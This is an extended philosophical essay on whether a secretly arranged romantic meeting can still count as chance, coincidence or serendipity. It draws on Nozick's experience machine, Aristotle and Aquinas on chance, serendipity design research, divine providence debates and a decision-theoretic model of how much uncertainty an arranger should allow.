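Consent has a similar limit, because someone who agrees to be deceived still loses contact with reality. Nozick's user chooses to enter the experience machine and then forgets having chosen. Nobody has wronged her, since she agreed to every falsehood she now believes, but Nozick still thinks her life lacks something important. Bramble adds the case of someone whom others plug in during sleep, without asking. That person loses contact with reality too, which also seems bad for them, but they are plainly wronged as well.

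Agreed selection differs from hidden selection in the same way. If Ana agreed to the selection, she can hardly accuse her friend of acting in secret. But if she wanted a meeting that nobody intended, she gave that up when she agreed.

Her agreement may even weaken the feeling. Nozick's user forgets everything, but Ana probably remembers what she said. Suppose that in the following year she gets talking to ten promising strangers, knowing that her friend will have arranged exactly one of the meetings. Without other evidence, she should think each meeting has a one in ten chance of being his doing, so she should slightly doubt even the nine that really happened by chance. For her belief in chance to stay as firm as it is in hidden selection, the friend would have to wait until she had forgotten the conversation or decided that he would never act on it.

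### What people say about the machine

When researchers have asked people Nozick's question, most have refused the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. Critics say these answers show less than they seem to.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a computer program and being offered the chance to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose to leave when they were told nothing about their real lives, but only 13 per cent did when the real life was in a maximum-security prison. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, the students split evenly. De Brigard concluded that people want to keep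 the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as another explanation and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replies that De Brigard's cases are open to status quo bias in the other direction, because the people in them already live in the machine. Rowland also thinks that the difference between the answers to the prison and Monaco versions shows people weighing reality against pleasure, which they would not do if reality meant nothing to them. The samples were also small, with only 24 students answering the prison version. Ana should still consider each pair of cases from both sides, as De Brigard's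 reversal does, because she has spent years believing in the accident and may just want to keep the life she has.

Another criticism is that people don't accept what the story tells them to assume. About a third of the students who refused in Weijers's survey gave reasons that ignored its assumptions, such as that the machine works perfectly. He classed another tenth as imagining things that weren't in the story, though this is partly unfair according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some of these students had called the machine unnatural, and Nozick himself refused partly because it was artificial. Guido Löhr found the same problem among philosophers, one of whom gave as his reason that his girlfriend would be sad. It affected 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

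Weijers counts some students as having misunderstood the story because they overlooked that life in the machine would still seem unpredictable and surprising. He is right if they wanted to feel surprised. But someone who wants the future to be really open would also turn down a machine that only made it seem open, and this wouldn't mean they had misunderstood the story.

People seem to refuse the experience machine in large part because of their relationships with others. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 Americans about a single-person machine, and 42 per cent said they should accept a place in it. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends were already in their own machines. Of these, 68 per cent said they should accept, although they would meet only simulations of the people they loved. Ana's relationships are real in hidden selection, so much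 of what people protect by refusing the machine is not at stake for her. Weijers's first survey therefore does not show that 84 per cent of people would mind an arranged meeting.

When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences, the share who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, so it raises a different question from Nozick's. That difference makes the result more interesting for Ana's case, because hidden selection also leaves her in touch with the world. People seem more willing to accept an artificial source of happiness when they can keep their surroundings. However, someone who takes the pill need not believe anything false, so the result does not show whether people would accept happiness that rests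 partly on a false belief.

Rowland's survey is the most like Ana's case. It revised one by Weijers, who had asked students to advise a stranger called Boris. Boris had spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, and now had to choose permanently between life in the machine and real life. About 55 per cent of the students recommended the machine. But nearly all of Boris's best experiences had happened there, so a student who valued reality might still have thought the pleasure mattered more. Rowland made the two lives equally happy and gave the revised story to 81 people, 73 of whom recommended real life. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

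The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious flaw that respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had considered this. The survey also asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, while most said that reality matters in itself. This seems a fair reply. A harder problem is that choosing reality in this version meant giving up nothing. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should then choose it, so the survey shows that people give reality some weight but not how much.

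The paired cases also can't show how much Ana cares about a real accident, because they hold everything else equal. To find out, we have to ask what she would give up for one. We might ask whether she would still choose the unarranged meeting if it had happened a month later, and then a year later, leaving her less time with Ben. If she would give up a month with him but not a year, she wants a real accident, but an arranger who saved her five years of loneliness has probably done her a favour.

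Her answer may also depend on her circumstances. In Weijers's later survey, people who had felt depressed during the previous week were more likely to accept the machine, although he tested many variables without correcting for the number of tests. If a similar pattern holds for arranged meetings, a lonely woman might care less about how she meets someone than she will once she is happily married.

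### When a desire fails and the person never knows

Many philosophers who reject hedonism because of the experience machine think that a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she wants. Most people want a real life, so this theory implies that the machine would be bad for most people, which seems right. But Lowe and Stenberg (2017) argue in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also a serious problem for desire theories like this one.

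The first of their two objections closely resembles the familiar objection to hedonism. Some people want to plug in, and a desire theory seems to imply that the machine would be good for them. Bramble finds this hard to believe. When he meets people who would welcome the machine, he feels that they are mistaken about more than their own preferences. Nozick held that connection to reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is important.

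The desire theory is easier to accept when applied to hidden selection. If Ana wants only the feeling of chance, the theory implies that she has lost nothing through the arranger's actions. Someone who agrees with Nozick would have to say that she has lost a little by being wrong about how she met her husband, even though she sincerely doesn't care. That is much less plausible than saying that a man in a tank has lost something by having no spouse.

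Lowe and Stenberg's second objection asks whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, it seems sensible to want what one can easily get, and a perfect machine would very easily satisfy a desire for pleasant experiences. An arranger could exploit the same reasoning. Suppose Ana wants a real accident, and before sending the vouchers he gradually persuades her that only the thrill of an accident matters. Hidden selection would then satisfy every desire she has. But her original value would still be unsatisfied, because he would only have replaced it with one that was easier to satisfy. An arranger who wants to give people what they value has to work with the values they already have, or at least let them change their minds on their own.

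Suppose the arranger leaves Ana's values alone. She wants a real accident, he sends the vouchers, and she dies at ninety without finding out. On the standard desire theory, she was worse off in this one respect throughout her marriage, even though a real accident would have felt the same to her. Many people find this strange because they think something can't harm a person unless it affects her experience. They may not hold this view consistently. Weijers reports that when he asks people without philosophical training whether an event can make their lives worse if they never feel its effects, they answer confidently, but their answers often contradict what they say about insults they never hear about.

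What the secret costs Ana depends on the theory of well-being and on what she wanted.

| Theory | She wants a real accident | She wants only the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | no loss | no loss |
| Hedonism that discounts pleasure in falsehoods | a small loss | no loss, if she enjoys only the feeling itself |
| Desire satisfaction | a loss that grows with the strength of the desire | no loss |
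| Desire satisfaction that also requires awareness | she misses a benefit | no loss |
| Nozick's view | some loss | some loss |

Ana's desire failed, because she wanted an accident and there was none. A hedonist can accept this and still say that the failure did her no harm. But people also have a claim to some say in how others treat them, even when it doesn't affect their well-being. A friend who promised to scatter someone's ashes at sea should do it, even if he thinks the dead no longer care. An arranger who knows that Ana wants a real accident has a similar reason not to fake one, though he may have a stronger reason to bring her and Ben together.

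He can't tell from Ana's later happiness whether he got it right. On her tenth anniversary, she will tell the story with the same pleasure whether or not the accident was real. If she finds out the truth the next day, she may be badly hurt, but her wish will have failed ten years earlier, when the vouchers worked.

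## Whether an arranged meeting can still be a coincidence

If Ana wants a meeting that nobody intended, hidden selection seems unable to give her one. An old objection is that the same meeting can be an arrangement for one person and chance for another. Thomas Aquinas put this argument together from ideas in Aristotle and Boethius, and researchers who design libraries and websites now use a very similar one.

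### The creditor and the buried gold

In *Physics, Book II*, Aristotle discusses people who said that nothing happens by chance. In their example, a man goes to market and finds someone he wanted to see but did not expect to meet. They said his wish to go shopping caused the meeting, which leaves nothing for chance to explain. Aristotle agreed that such events have causes. But people still say some events happen by chance and others do not, and he wanted to know the difference.

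Aristotle answered with the case of a man collecting money for a feast, who goes somewhere for another reason, perhaps to see a show, and happens to get his money there. He got it by chance because he didn't go there for the money, would have done so if he had known, and doesn't usually go there to collect. Aristotle calls chance an incidental cause. If a builder also plays the flute, then a flute player caused the house, but only incidentally, because he built it through his skill as a builder. In the same way, the man's wish to see the show was an incidental cause of his getting the money.

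Ana meets all these conditions whether or not someone arranged the meeting. She went to the shop for reasons of her own, would have gone to meet Ben if she had known about him, and doesn't usually fall in love there. The condition about what usually happens also excludes some meetings nobody intended. If Ana and Ben had taken the same train every morning for a year, finding each other on it would not be chance by Aristotle's standard.

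Boethius, a Roman philosopher of the early sixth century, took up the definition in a dialogue with the character Philosophy. She argues that every event has a cause, since nothing comes from nothing. But if a man digs his field to plant it and finds gold that someone else buried there for another reason, he has found it by chance, because neither of them intended him to find it. Chance, on this definition, is an unexpected result of causes that come together, each serving some other purpose.

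The farmer's gold is an unsought find, but the creditor's money isn't quite one, because he was trying to collect it, though he hadn't gone there to do so. Walpole would not have called it serendipity. Royston Roberts called such cases "pseudoserendipity" (cited in Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, 2014, *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context*). If Ana had spent two years on dating sites and then met Ben while buying a birthday card, she would resemble the creditor, because she had been looking for a partner but nobody had intended that meeting.

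So far, whether Ana met Ben by chance has depended on her own purposes. But Boethius's definition mentions the purposes of both people. Suppose the farmer's father had buried the gold where he knew his son would dig in the spring. The son would be just as astonished, but his find would no longer fit the definition, because one of the two people intended it. The arranger in hidden selection is much like the father.

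Some of Aristotle's other examples also count against calling an arranged meeting a coincidence. In one, a stranger happens to arrive, pays a captive's ransom and leaves. Aristotle says the stranger came by chance because he had not come for that purpose. The captive's intentions and expectations don't matter. In another example, a stone falls and hits a man. Aristotle says it fell "spontaneously", his wider term for such events, because it did not fall in order to hit the man, as it might have if somebody had dropped it. In both cases he asks whether anyone aimed at the result, not only the person it affected.

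### Aquinas's two servants

In the thirteenth century, Aquinas imagined a master who sends a servant somewhere without telling him that he has already sent another servant there. In *Of God and His Creatures*, a translation of one of his major works, he says that their meeting is luck and chance for the servant, but for the master "it is an arrangement". He repeats the example in *Whether there be such a thing as fate* and adds one that is even closer to hidden selection. Somebody who knows where a treasure is buried gets a countryman, who doesn't know, to dig a grave there. The countryman finds gold while digging for another reason, as in Boethius's example, but here someone intended him to find it.

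Aquinas also explains how anyone could intend an accident. Digging a grave and finding a treasure merely happen to go together. He thought that a natural cause tends towards a single effect, so no star could have the specific effect of making a gravedigger find treasure. But a mind can combine the two in one thought, "The digger of a grave found a treasure", and so it can also bring them about together. Rain might drive both Ana and Ben into the bookshop, but only someone who had thought of them as a couple could send them there to meet.

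Aquinas wanted to reconcile chance with divine providence, the doctrine that God orders everything that happens. He held that a meeting can be chance in relation to the people involved, although nothing is chance in relation to God. In *Divine Providence does not Exclude Fortune and Chance*, he also argues that providence requires chance. In a world with many different causes, some will coincide, as when a man goes to market to sell something and finds his debtor there. And because no limited agent can intend everything that may happen, some events will always be unintended by the agents involved.

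Applied to hidden selection, the argument runs as follows.

1. An event is chance for a person if it results from something she did for another purpose, and she neither intended nor foresaw it.
2. Ana went to the shop to use a voucher, and she neither intended nor foresaw meeting Ben.
3. So the meeting was chance for Ana.
4. The arranger's intentions do not alter what Ana intended or foresaw.
5. So the meeting was chance for Ana even though the arranger intended it.

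The argument works, but its first step is close to a definition of an unsought find. It shows that an arranger can give Ana an unsought find, however carefully he plans, but not that he can give her a coincidence, because he intended the meeting. The conclusion must keep the words "for Ana". A woman who comes home to a surprise party did not expect to find her friends there, but she would not call their presence a coincidence.

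The argument also does not show that the outcome was open. One person can intend an event that another does not, but the event's objective probability is the same for both. Once the master has given his orders to two obedient servants, they will very probably meet, and this is as true for them as for him.

A human arranger is less powerful than Aquinas's God, who works directly on people's choices. The arranger is more like Aquinas's guardian angels, who can only persuade and sometimes fail. But the possibility of failure does not make a successful arrangement a coincidence, just as an archer who hits a target he could easily have missed still hits it on purpose.

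Suppose the plan had failed because both vouchers were lost in the post, but Ana and Ben met anyway that afternoon when they took shelter from the rain in the same shop. The arranger intended them to meet, but his intention played no part in the meeting, so it would still be a coincidence in every sense Ana could care about. The definition should therefore be refined so that an intention rules out a coincidence only if it helps to bring the event about. Otherwise, a chance meeting would not count as a coincidence if Ana's mother had merely hoped that her daughter would meet someone nice.

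### What people mean by a chance meeting

We can tell which sense of "chance" people mean by asking what they would take back if they learned that a meeting had been arranged. Before the first servant hears about the master's plan, he might say, "I had no idea he would be there" and "We ran into each other by chance." Afterwards the first statement is still true, but he would probably take back the second, saying he had thought it was chance until he learned that the master had sent them both. If so, he uses "by chance" to mean that nobody planned the meeting. This seems to be the usual meaning when people talk about meeting someone, and "coincidence" has that meaning even more clearly.

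Religious believers are a harder case. A woman who thinks that God intends every event in detail still distinguishes running into a friend from keeping an appointment. Presumably she means that no human being planned the encounter, and Aquinas's account fits her view well. A meeting that someone arranged is not a coincidence even in this narrower sense, so an arranger who hears Ana talk about providence should not conclude that she wouldn't mind a matchmaker.

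Learning that the master arranged the meeting could change more than whether the servant calls it a coincidence. Before, he could explain the meeting only by citing two separate errands. Now he can ask why the master wanted it. If the two servants are brothers who had not seen each other for years, and the master wanted to give them an afternoon together, the servant has reason to be grateful. He has reason to be resentful if the master was using them to find out whether they would gossip about him. While he thought the meeting was a coincidence, he had no reason to feel either way towards anyone.

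A servant who cared only about the unsought find can welcome the news about his brother without reservation, because he was still surprised by something good and has now discovered a kindness as well. If he treasured the meeting as a coincidence, he has lost something, although he may decide that he prefers the kindness. Ana could feel this way about a friend who sent the vouchers, and her gratitude would not prove that she had never wanted an accident.

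The master could also have caused the meeting without intending it. Suppose he sent one servant to market for oil and the other for wine, and never considered that they might meet. Then the meeting was a coincidence for all three. The case is less clear if he realised that they would probably meet but did not care. By the definition, the meeting was still a coincidence, because he did not intend it. Aquinas might disagree, since he says together that nothing is chance for God and that nothing is unforeseen by God.

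This matters when the arranger knows a great deal. Suppose he opens the reading evening for strangers knowing that Ana and Ben will both come and that they will like each other. To tell whether he intended their meeting or only foresaw it, we should ask what he would have done on hearing that Ben was away that week. If he would have moved the evening for Ben's sake, he intended the meeting, and the evening was a hidden selection with other guests present. If he would have gone ahead without giving it a thought, Ana and Ben met by coincidence.

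### Can anyone plan serendipity?

People who study serendipity have had the same dispute. Pek van Andel, who collected examples of it from science, technology and art, defined it in *Anatomy of the Unsought Finding* (1994) as "the art of making an unsought finding". He wrote that as soon as he could plan or programme serendipity, "it cannot be called serendipity anymore". At most, he thought, he could programme a computer to alert its user to anything unforeseen and encourage the user to investigate.

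Van Andel is plainly right that people cannot plan their own serendipitous finds. If Ana goes to the bookshop in order to stumble on a husband, she is looking for one. But his definition does not rule out finds that someone else has planned. A finding is unsought if the finder was not seeking it, and the countryman in Aquinas's example was not seeking treasure. To show that the countryman's find is not serendipity, van Andel would need a further condition, such as Walpole's requirement that the discovery be accidental. We would then have to ask again whether it is enough for the discovery to be an accident from the finder's point of view.

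Björneborn (2017), in *Three key affordances for serendipity*, thinks an arranged encounter can still be serendipitous. He writes that serendipity may be "intended by designers, but must always be unplanned by users". He defines serendipity as coming across things, information or other people that interest you without having planned to. He prefers "unplanned" to "unexpected" because a reader who finds an unfamiliar book in a library didn't plan to find it, but does expect a library to contain books. Ana's conversation at the reading evening for strangers would also count as serendipity by this definition.

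The designer and the user stand in the same relation as Aquinas's master and servant. But Björneborn also has a second reply, easily confused with the first, that nobody can engineer serendipity itself. Designers can only provide what he calls affordances, which are possibilities an environment offers to people able and inclined to use them. For instance, a library can make unplanned finds more likely by leaving trolleys of returned books where readers can browse them. Nobody decides which reader will find which book, and many readers will walk past.

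If the user only has to not have planned the encounter, hidden selection qualifies, since Ana planned nothing. But the library's designer does much less than the arranger in hidden selection. A librarian who leaves the trolley out intends readers to find something, while one who slips a particular novel onto it just before Ana arrives intends her to find that novel. Ana plans neither find, but only the first is a coincidence. Björneborn's examples are mostly like the first case, which makes his slogan seem less problematic than it is.

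Later writers have offered both replies to van Andel. Smets (2025), in *Intended, afforded, and experienced serendipity*, separates what a designer intends, what the system makes possible and what the user experiences. She argues that the paradox disappears because designing for serendipity always refers to what the designer intends. *The Serendiptionnaire* adopts her framework but says it works because the design is not deterministic, so users may or may not experience serendipity. Only this second reason limits how closely a designer may control the result, and the limit is loose, because even a very reliable plan is not deterministic.

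Hidden selection easily fits Smets's framework. The arranger intended a lucky meeting, the vouchers made it possible, and Ana experienced it. Smets acknowledges that her model does not rule out what Urbano Reviglio calls "manipulative serendipity", and she has written elsewhere about designers whose aims differ from those of their users. The framework helps describe what happened, but someone who values coincidence will want to know what the designer intended for her in particular.

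Some computer scientists have used "serendipity" even more broadly. Corneli and colleagues describe a project on planning for serendipity in search and rescue, in which a person on the way to treat casualties meets a robot in the hallway carrying the medical kit he was about to fetch. The project's researchers counted the meeting as serendipitous because it made his plan easier to carry out. The meeting pleasantly surprised him, but the robot was there because its planning software had predicted that he would need the kit. Corneli and colleagues note that this use of the word appears to conflict with its usual meaning in science. They agree with van Andel that nobody can produce serendipity on demand, but think a suitable design can raise a system's potential for it.

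### Events that are both chancy and guided

Philosophers of religion have pursued the question furthest, mainly because they want to know whether God could have guided evolution if mutations happen by chance. *Van Inwagen, Divine Guidedness, and the Meaning of “Chance”* (2023) argues that the two ideas are consistent. A long series of mutations in various species can be random, in the sense that knowing some of them never helps anyone predict the next, even if an intelligent agent chose every one. This is possible because randomness in this sense depends on how the mutations relate to one another, not on whether someone outside the series chose them.

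The consistency is real, but it doesn't help Ana much. Suppose a friend secretly arranged twenty encounters for her over ten years, at such irregular intervals that no statistician could find a pattern. The encounters would look random, but he would have intended every one. A person who wants coincidence cares how the events came about, and the absence of a pattern doesn't settle that.

The article also describes another sense of chance, used in biology. Biologists call mutations chance events because a mutation's usefulness to a species doesn't affect how likely it is to occur. A meeting arranged by hidden selection isn't a chance event in this sense either. The arranger sent Ben to the bookshop because he would suit Ana, so his suitability made her more likely to meet him.

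The philosopher René van Woudenberg has defined a sense of "chance" in which a chance event is one that no intelligent agent intentionally brought about and that the laws of nature did not make necessary. Someone who holds that this is what "chance" means will object that arguments for guided chance shift the word's meaning, from an event that nobody intended to one that is merely unpredictable or unexpected by the person it happened to. The article replies that biologists do not need van Woudenberg's sense, because evolutionary theory does not cover whether agents are involved.

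That is a good reply on behalf of biologists, but Ana's wish is not a scientific theory. If she wants a meeting that nobody arranged, an arranger cannot satisfy her by pointing out that "chance" has other meanings. The objection does not apply to an arranger who promises only an unsought find, because he does not claim that the meeting was unintended.

Koons (2022), in *Reconciling Meticulous Divine Providence with Objective Chance*, considers whether God could intend particular events that also have a real probability of not happening. He reports an example from the philosopher Alexander Pruss of a coin-flipper skilled enough to produce heads or tails at will. If about half his tosses come up heads, that is because he wanted them to, not because the coin is physically symmetrical. Similarly, an arranger could make sure that Ana met interesting strangers no more often than her neighbours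 did. Her social life would then look statistically normal, but that would not make any of the meetings a coincidence.

Koons also discusses the view, derived from Aquinas, that an event can be chancy with respect to created causes and settled with respect to God. Pruss objects that, on this view, a created cause produces its effect if and only if God wills it to. If the cause has a one in four chance of producing the effect, then God must have a one in four chance of willing it, as though his choice were random. Koons still thinks a version of Aquinas's view is part of the right answer. The difficulty doesn't arise for the two servants, because the master's decision and their meeting are separate events. The servants could have failed to meet even after he gave the orders, if one of them had fallen ill on the way.

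The philosopher Peter van Inwagen offers a better model of how someone can arrange an outcome through chance. He describes a device that measures the area inside an irregular curve on a screen by picking points at random and counting how many fall inside the curve. If 300 out of 1,000 do, the curve encloses about 30 per cent of the screen. The position of each point is due to chance, but the engineers who built the device had a purpose for the points as a whole. Critics have noted that the points give the right answer only because the device confines them to the screen, so chance operates within limits that somebody set.

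Shared place works much the same way. If 30 people come to the reading evening, they could form 435 pairs, and the arranger had no particular pair in mind. He can take credit for friendships forming there. But nobody intended Ana to meet Ben, so she can know everything about how the evening was arranged and still say they met by coincidence.

Even when an arranger secretly selects who will meet, some parts of the meeting are still coincidences, because no arranger intends every detail. The arranger wanted Ana and Ben to be in the shop together, but he may not have known that Ben would pick up the book Ana's grandmother used to read to her, which led her to speak to him. If she treasures that part of the story, she is right to call it a coincidence, even though she is mistaken about why they were both in the shop.

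## When the arranger uses a random draw

When Nozick revised the experience machine in 1989, he allowed for people who would miss being uncertain about the future. A user could add an "optional random device" and let "various preselected alternatives" depend on it. For example, she might list ten happy careers and let the device select one. Nobody would know beforehand which career she would have, but she could be sure it would be a happy one because she had listed only happy ones.

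Hidden draw works in the same way, with 100 suitable partners in place of the careers. The draw left open whom Ana would meet, but she was very likely to meet someone suitable. Suppose the plan to bring the chosen person to the shop works 95 times in 100. Before the draw, Ana had a 95 per cent chance of meeting somebody suitable that afternoon, but her chance of meeting Ben was 0.95 × 0.01, or just under 1 per cent.

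Ana may like to think that she could easily have married someone else, or that she could easily have met nobody. The draw gives her the first but not the second. People who say "if I'd caught the earlier bus, we would never have met" could mean either. To find out which matters to her, the arranger could ask Ana whether she would still find the meeting remarkable if another good match would have come through the door in Ben's place.

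### Settling that someone comes without settling who

In *The Place of Chance in a World Sustained by God* (1988), van Inwagen describes a God who leaves things open in a similar way. Suppose two initial states of the universe, X and Y, would have served God's purposes equally well. God decrees "Let either X or Y be", and one of them results without God settling which. Van Inwagen prefers this to a God who picks X for no reason, because he can't believe that the divine nature contains anything like a coin-tossing mechanism. In *God, Knowledge & Mystery*, their review of his essays, Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1998) don't see the problem and ask which perfection God would lack if he chose arbitrarily between equally good options. *The Nature of Providence, II*, a set of lecture notes, treats the dispute as being about whether the chance lies inside God or between God and the world.

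An arranger can also either use a random device or pick a name from his list on a whim. If the whim could just as easily have gone another way, Ben's arrival was as open as it would have been with the device. A woman who still prefers the device must care about something besides openness, probably whether another person chose her husband.

Van Inwagen's model also shows that a draw limits what the arranger's purposes can explain. He imagines a woman, Alice, who dies in an accident. There may be a reason why God made a world in which such accidents happen, but no reason why Alice in particular had to die. Likewise, someone suitable turned up for Ana that afternoon because the arranger saw to it, but only the workings of the device explain why it was Ben rather than one of the other 99.

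In *Comment on Van Inwagen's "The Place of Chance in a World Sustained by God"*, the philosopher Alfred Freddoso (1987) objects that van Inwagen leaves too much out of God's plan. Suppose God decrees X-or-Y and X results. Van Inwagen accepts that God knows the future, so God must have issued the decree knowing that X would result, rather than looking afterwards to see which he had got, an idea Freddoso finds demeaning. On Freddoso's theory, issuing the decree with that knowledge is simply a way of decreeing X. He thinks even someone who rejects the theory should admit that it is an exaggeration to say that X was in nobody's plan.

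The arranger in hidden draw switched on the device without knowing whom it would pick, then looked to see. That is no disgrace for a human being, so Freddoso's objection doesn't apply to him. But once he had read Ben's name, he intended Ana to meet Ben. He could have avoided this by having the device post the invitation itself, so that he never learned the name. He would still have intended Ana to meet somebody on the list, though, and a woman who wants a meeting that nobody planned could reasonably object to that too.

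An outcome can therefore be open without being a coincidence. Freddoso accepts a version of this. He believes that God intends or knowingly permits every event, yet he also allows that many events have no determining cause and might well not have happened. In *Divine Providence and Chance in the World*, Łukasiewicz (2020) separates six things that people call chance: events without a cause, events that nobody intended, events that no mind within time could predict, pointless events, improbable events, and coincidences of separate causal chains. A draw can make Ben's arrival improbable and hard to predict, but a planned meeting still has a purpose and is still intended.

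The philosopher Peter Geach allowed even less room for chance than Freddoso did. *Providence and Evil* (Geach, 1977) has a chapter called "The Ordainer of the Lottery", which Guillon (2020) discusses in *Divine Providence*. Geach held that providence orders every event, however trivial, including the casting of lots by which the apostles chose Matthias over Justus to replace Judas. If he was right, God also ordained the result of the arranger's random device, and the arranger only passed the decision to God.

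Guillon finds this hard to believe of every movement of every particle. He sees no reason for a loving God to care which way a proton goes if it makes no difference to any creature's life. He prefers the view that God leaves such things to chance but attends to anything that affects a creature's well-being. On this view, God would not leave Ana's marriage to a random device without a specific reason.

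The arranger in the hidden draw case is a little like Guillon's God, since he left open only what made no difference to him. He considered all 100 people suitable and did not mind which of them came. But Ana loves Ben and has never heard of the other 99, so the draw decided something very important for her. An arranger can therefore leave open something that matters a great deal to someone else without giving up anything he cares about.

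### Does the probability matter once the meeting has happened?

Someone might say that Ana has no reason to care about any of this now. She met Ben, so what does it matter how probable it was? Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, call the principle behind this reaction chance neutrality. It holds that once a person knows whether something happened, the chance it had should make no difference to how good or bad they find it. In symbols,

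V(⟨Ch(Aᵢ) = αᵢ⟩ ∩ Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ).

Here A₁, A₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, only one of which will occur. The expression in angle brackets lists the chance of each, and V measures how desirable a person finds it that something is true. The left side is the desirability of an outcome having occurred when the outcomes had certain chances, and the right side is the desirability of that outcome having occurred, with no chances specified. According to chance neutrality, the two are equal.

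*Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) gives an example that makes the principle attractive. If you find a lottery ticket, you should hope it comes from a small lottery, where it has a better chance of winning. But once you know it is the winning ticket, it would be irrational to prefer that it came from a small one.

Stefánsson and Bradley argue that a rational person may nevertheless reject the principle. They describe a mountaineer who doesn't want to die but values climbing partly because it is dangerous. She avoids climbs that are too risky and finds safe ones hardly worth doing. In another example, Bob's father wants to give a spare watch to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch, but he is outraged until his father agrees to toss a coin for it. He thinks going without the watch is far worse if he never had a chance of getting it than if he had a fair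 one.

The mountaineer wants more than excitement, since she would value a simulated climb much less even if it excited her just as much. Even if fair treatment is what Bob really wants, his father can't provide it without giving him a chance of the watch, because having that chance is part of being treated fairly.

Another reply, following the philosopher John Broome, is to describe the outcomes more finely. Bob then compares "no watch, fairly treated" with "no watch, unfairly treated", and chance neutrality still holds. Stefánsson and Bradley object that it holds in name only, because the chance is now part of the outcome. The choice of description makes little practical difference to an arranger. If Ana wants "a meeting with Ben that might not have happened", the arranger has to provide a meeting that really might not have happened.

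Their main argument is more general.

1. The desirability of a lottery is the average desirability of its outcomes, each taken together with the chances and weighted by how strongly the person expects it.
2. If chance neutrality holds, the chances make no difference to the desirability of each outcome, so we can leave them out.
3. By the Principal Principle, a person who knows the chances should expect each outcome to the degree of its chance.
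4. So the desirability of a lottery is the sum of V(Aᵢ) × αᵢ over its outcomes. They call this linearity.
5. Rationality requires the Principal Principle but does not require linearity.
6. So rationality does not require chance neutrality.

They support the fifth step with a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a person would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110, however rich she was. If linearity holds and each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the last, she must also refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum at all. Refusing the small bet may be sensible, but it would be absurd if that obliged her to refuse the large one.

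A defender of chance neutrality could reject the first step instead. Some theories of choice, which Stefánsson and Bradley discuss, explain cautious betting as the result of giving some probabilities extra weight when evaluating a gamble. On these theories, the cautious bettor need not value chances. So the argument from betting is not decisive, and the examples of the mountaineer and Bob seem to support Ana better. Like the mountaineer, she values a success partly because it might not have come. The argument doesn't imply that everyone should feel this way, only that she isn't confused if she does.

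A person who learns a probability may also infer other things from it. If Ana discovers that her meeting with Ben was 95 per cent likely, she will guess that somebody arranged it, and she may mind that more than the high probability. Stefánsson and Bradley address a similar difficulty by restating chance neutrality for complete descriptions of what happened, so that learning the chances adds no information about it. Ana can do much the same by comparing two successful versions of hidden selection, one in which the vouchers had a 95 per cent chance of working and one in which they had a 30 per cent chance. If she prefers the less reliable version, she values an open outcome.

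### How much failure to accept

An arranger who wants to give such a person an open outcome must let some good meetings fail. How many should he accept? Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A good meeting is worth 10 to Ana, plus k(1 − q) if its probability was q. The number k measures how much she values its having been uncertain. If the plan fails, she gets 0. The expected value of the plan is then

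q(10 + k(1 − q)).

| Probability of success, q | Value of a success if k = 20 | Expected value if k = 20 | Expected value if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 10.8 | 9.45 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 11.25 | 8.44 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 6.25 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 6.25 | 3.44 |

If k is 20, the best plan succeeds three times in four and has an expected value of 11.25, compared with 10 for a plan that is certain to work. If k is 5, any reduction in the probability of success lowers the expected value. In general, the expected value is highest when 10 + k − 2kq = 0, so the best probability is q = ½ + 5/k. This is below one only if k is more than 10. It stays above one half however large k is, so even someone who values uncertainty very highly should want the plan to be more likely to work than not.

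A k above 10 would be very high, since it means that the uncertainty of a very unlikely meeting would add more to Ana's life than the meeting itself. Someone who treasures the thought that she might never have met her husband, but treasures her husband much more, has a lower k. On these assumptions, an arranger who wants to do his best for Ana should make the plan as reliable as he can, even though this sacrifices something she values.

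In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley argues that if two acts have the same two possible outcomes, we should choose the one that makes the better outcome more likely. If k is zero, this principle rules out lowering the chance of success on purpose. If k is above zero, the two acts do not have the same outcomes, because a meeting that could have failed is worth more to Ana than one that was certain, so she can accept the principle and still prefer the risk.

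A plan can raise the average value and still leave some people worse off. Suppose an arranger uses the 75 per cent plan for 100 people whose k is 20. About 75 of them have meetings worth 15 each, for a total of 1,125, compared with 1,000 if every meeting were certain. The other 25 meet nobody. All 100 had the same prospects beforehand, which would probably satisfy Bob. But the arranger would find it hard to tell one of the 25 that he could have introduced her to someone and had lowered the odds for her own good.

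He also has to estimate k. If he assumes it is 20 and chooses the 75 per cent plan, but it is actually 5, she loses about 1.56 units compared with certainty. If he chooses certainty when k is 20, she loses 1.25 units compared with the best plan. If he thinks both values are equally likely, the best probability is 90 per cent, which gains her about a tenth of a unit over certainty. The risk is hardly worth taking unless he has good evidence that she cares a great deal about it.

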